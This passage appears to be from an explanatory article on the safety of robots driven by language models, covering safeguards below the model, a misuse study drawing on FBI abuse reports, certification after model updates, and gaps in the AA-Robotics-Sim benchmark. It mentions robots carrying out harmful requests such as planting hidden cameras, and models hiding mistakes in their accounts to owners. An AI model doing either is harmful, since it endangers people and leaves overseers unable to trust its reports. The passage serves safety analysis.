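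Better perception also makes a robot more capable of doing harm on request. Missed grasps probably caused many of the failures when models attempted hazardous tasks, and a robot with better perception misses fewer grasps. The overall effect on safety therefore depends on whether models learn to recognise danger at least as quickly as they learn to handle objects.

### Safeguards outside the model

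Popular AI recommends putting the most important safeguards below the model, where its decisions can't override them. These include limits on the robot's movements, emergency stops, authorisation requirements, and interlocks, which block an action unless some condition holds. For example, an interlock might keep a cooker off while the robot's arm is above it.

Such limits would help much more with some failures than with others. The software could keep the robot out of a private office by checking its position against a map, whatever commands the model gave. It could also keep its own record of where the robot went, so the owner wouldn't have to rely on the model's account.

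Knives are a harder problem because a robot can hand one to a toddler slowly and gently, without exceeding any limit on speed or force. A rule against carrying knives near children would need software that recognises both, which brings back the problem of perception. The simplest solution is to keep the knives in a drawer that the robot can't open, but that would limit how much it can help with cooking.

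An emergency stop also may not help if the person next to the button is the one who wants the harm. Robotics researchers studied this kind of abuse before the newest models came out. Lindahl (2025) describes a study in the International Journal of Social Robotics that tested robots controlled by language models in situations such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older adult at home. The researchers based the harmful tasks partly on FBI reports of abuse involving technology, such as stalking people with tracking devices and spy cameras. Limits on a robot's speed and force wouldn't prevent it from planting a hidden camera, because it can do that slowly and gently.

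The researchers called for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine. Certifying robots that run on language models would be difficult, because a company can replace the model with a software update. A certificate for a robot with Fable 5.1 would be weak evidence that the same robot is safe with Fable 5.2. The certifier would have to repeat at least some of the tests after every such update, including the ones on a robot.

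### What a high score in AA-Robotics-Sim leaves open

None of the ten success conditions in AA-Robotics-Sim mentions a person, so a robot could swing its arm dangerously close to someone's face while carrying the box and still get 100 points for putting it on the shelf. A few of the conditions reward care with objects. The robot must not spill too much water or move the package on its way to the goal, and Artificial Analysis also has a bonus task called "fragile dishwasher".

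The benchmark also contains no request that the robot ought to refuse, so refusing a task can only lower the score. A model that does whatever anyone asks and a model that refuses dangerous requests could therefore both score 71.0. The score doesn't depend on honesty either, because the conditions concern the state of the scene, not the model's account of what happened.

Artificial Analysis could measure some of this without designing new tasks. It could use the simulator's data to publish how often the robot hit something, how hard, and what it knocked over. After each episode, it could ask the model whether anything had gone wrong and compare the answer with the simulator's record. This would show how often models hide their mistakes during ordinary work, complementing scenarios that researchers designed to provoke failures.

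Testing for other kinds of harm would require new scenes. For example, a child could walk up to the open rack in some dishwasher episodes while the robot is holding a knife. The right response might be to stop and wait, but the current rules would score that lower than loading the knife.
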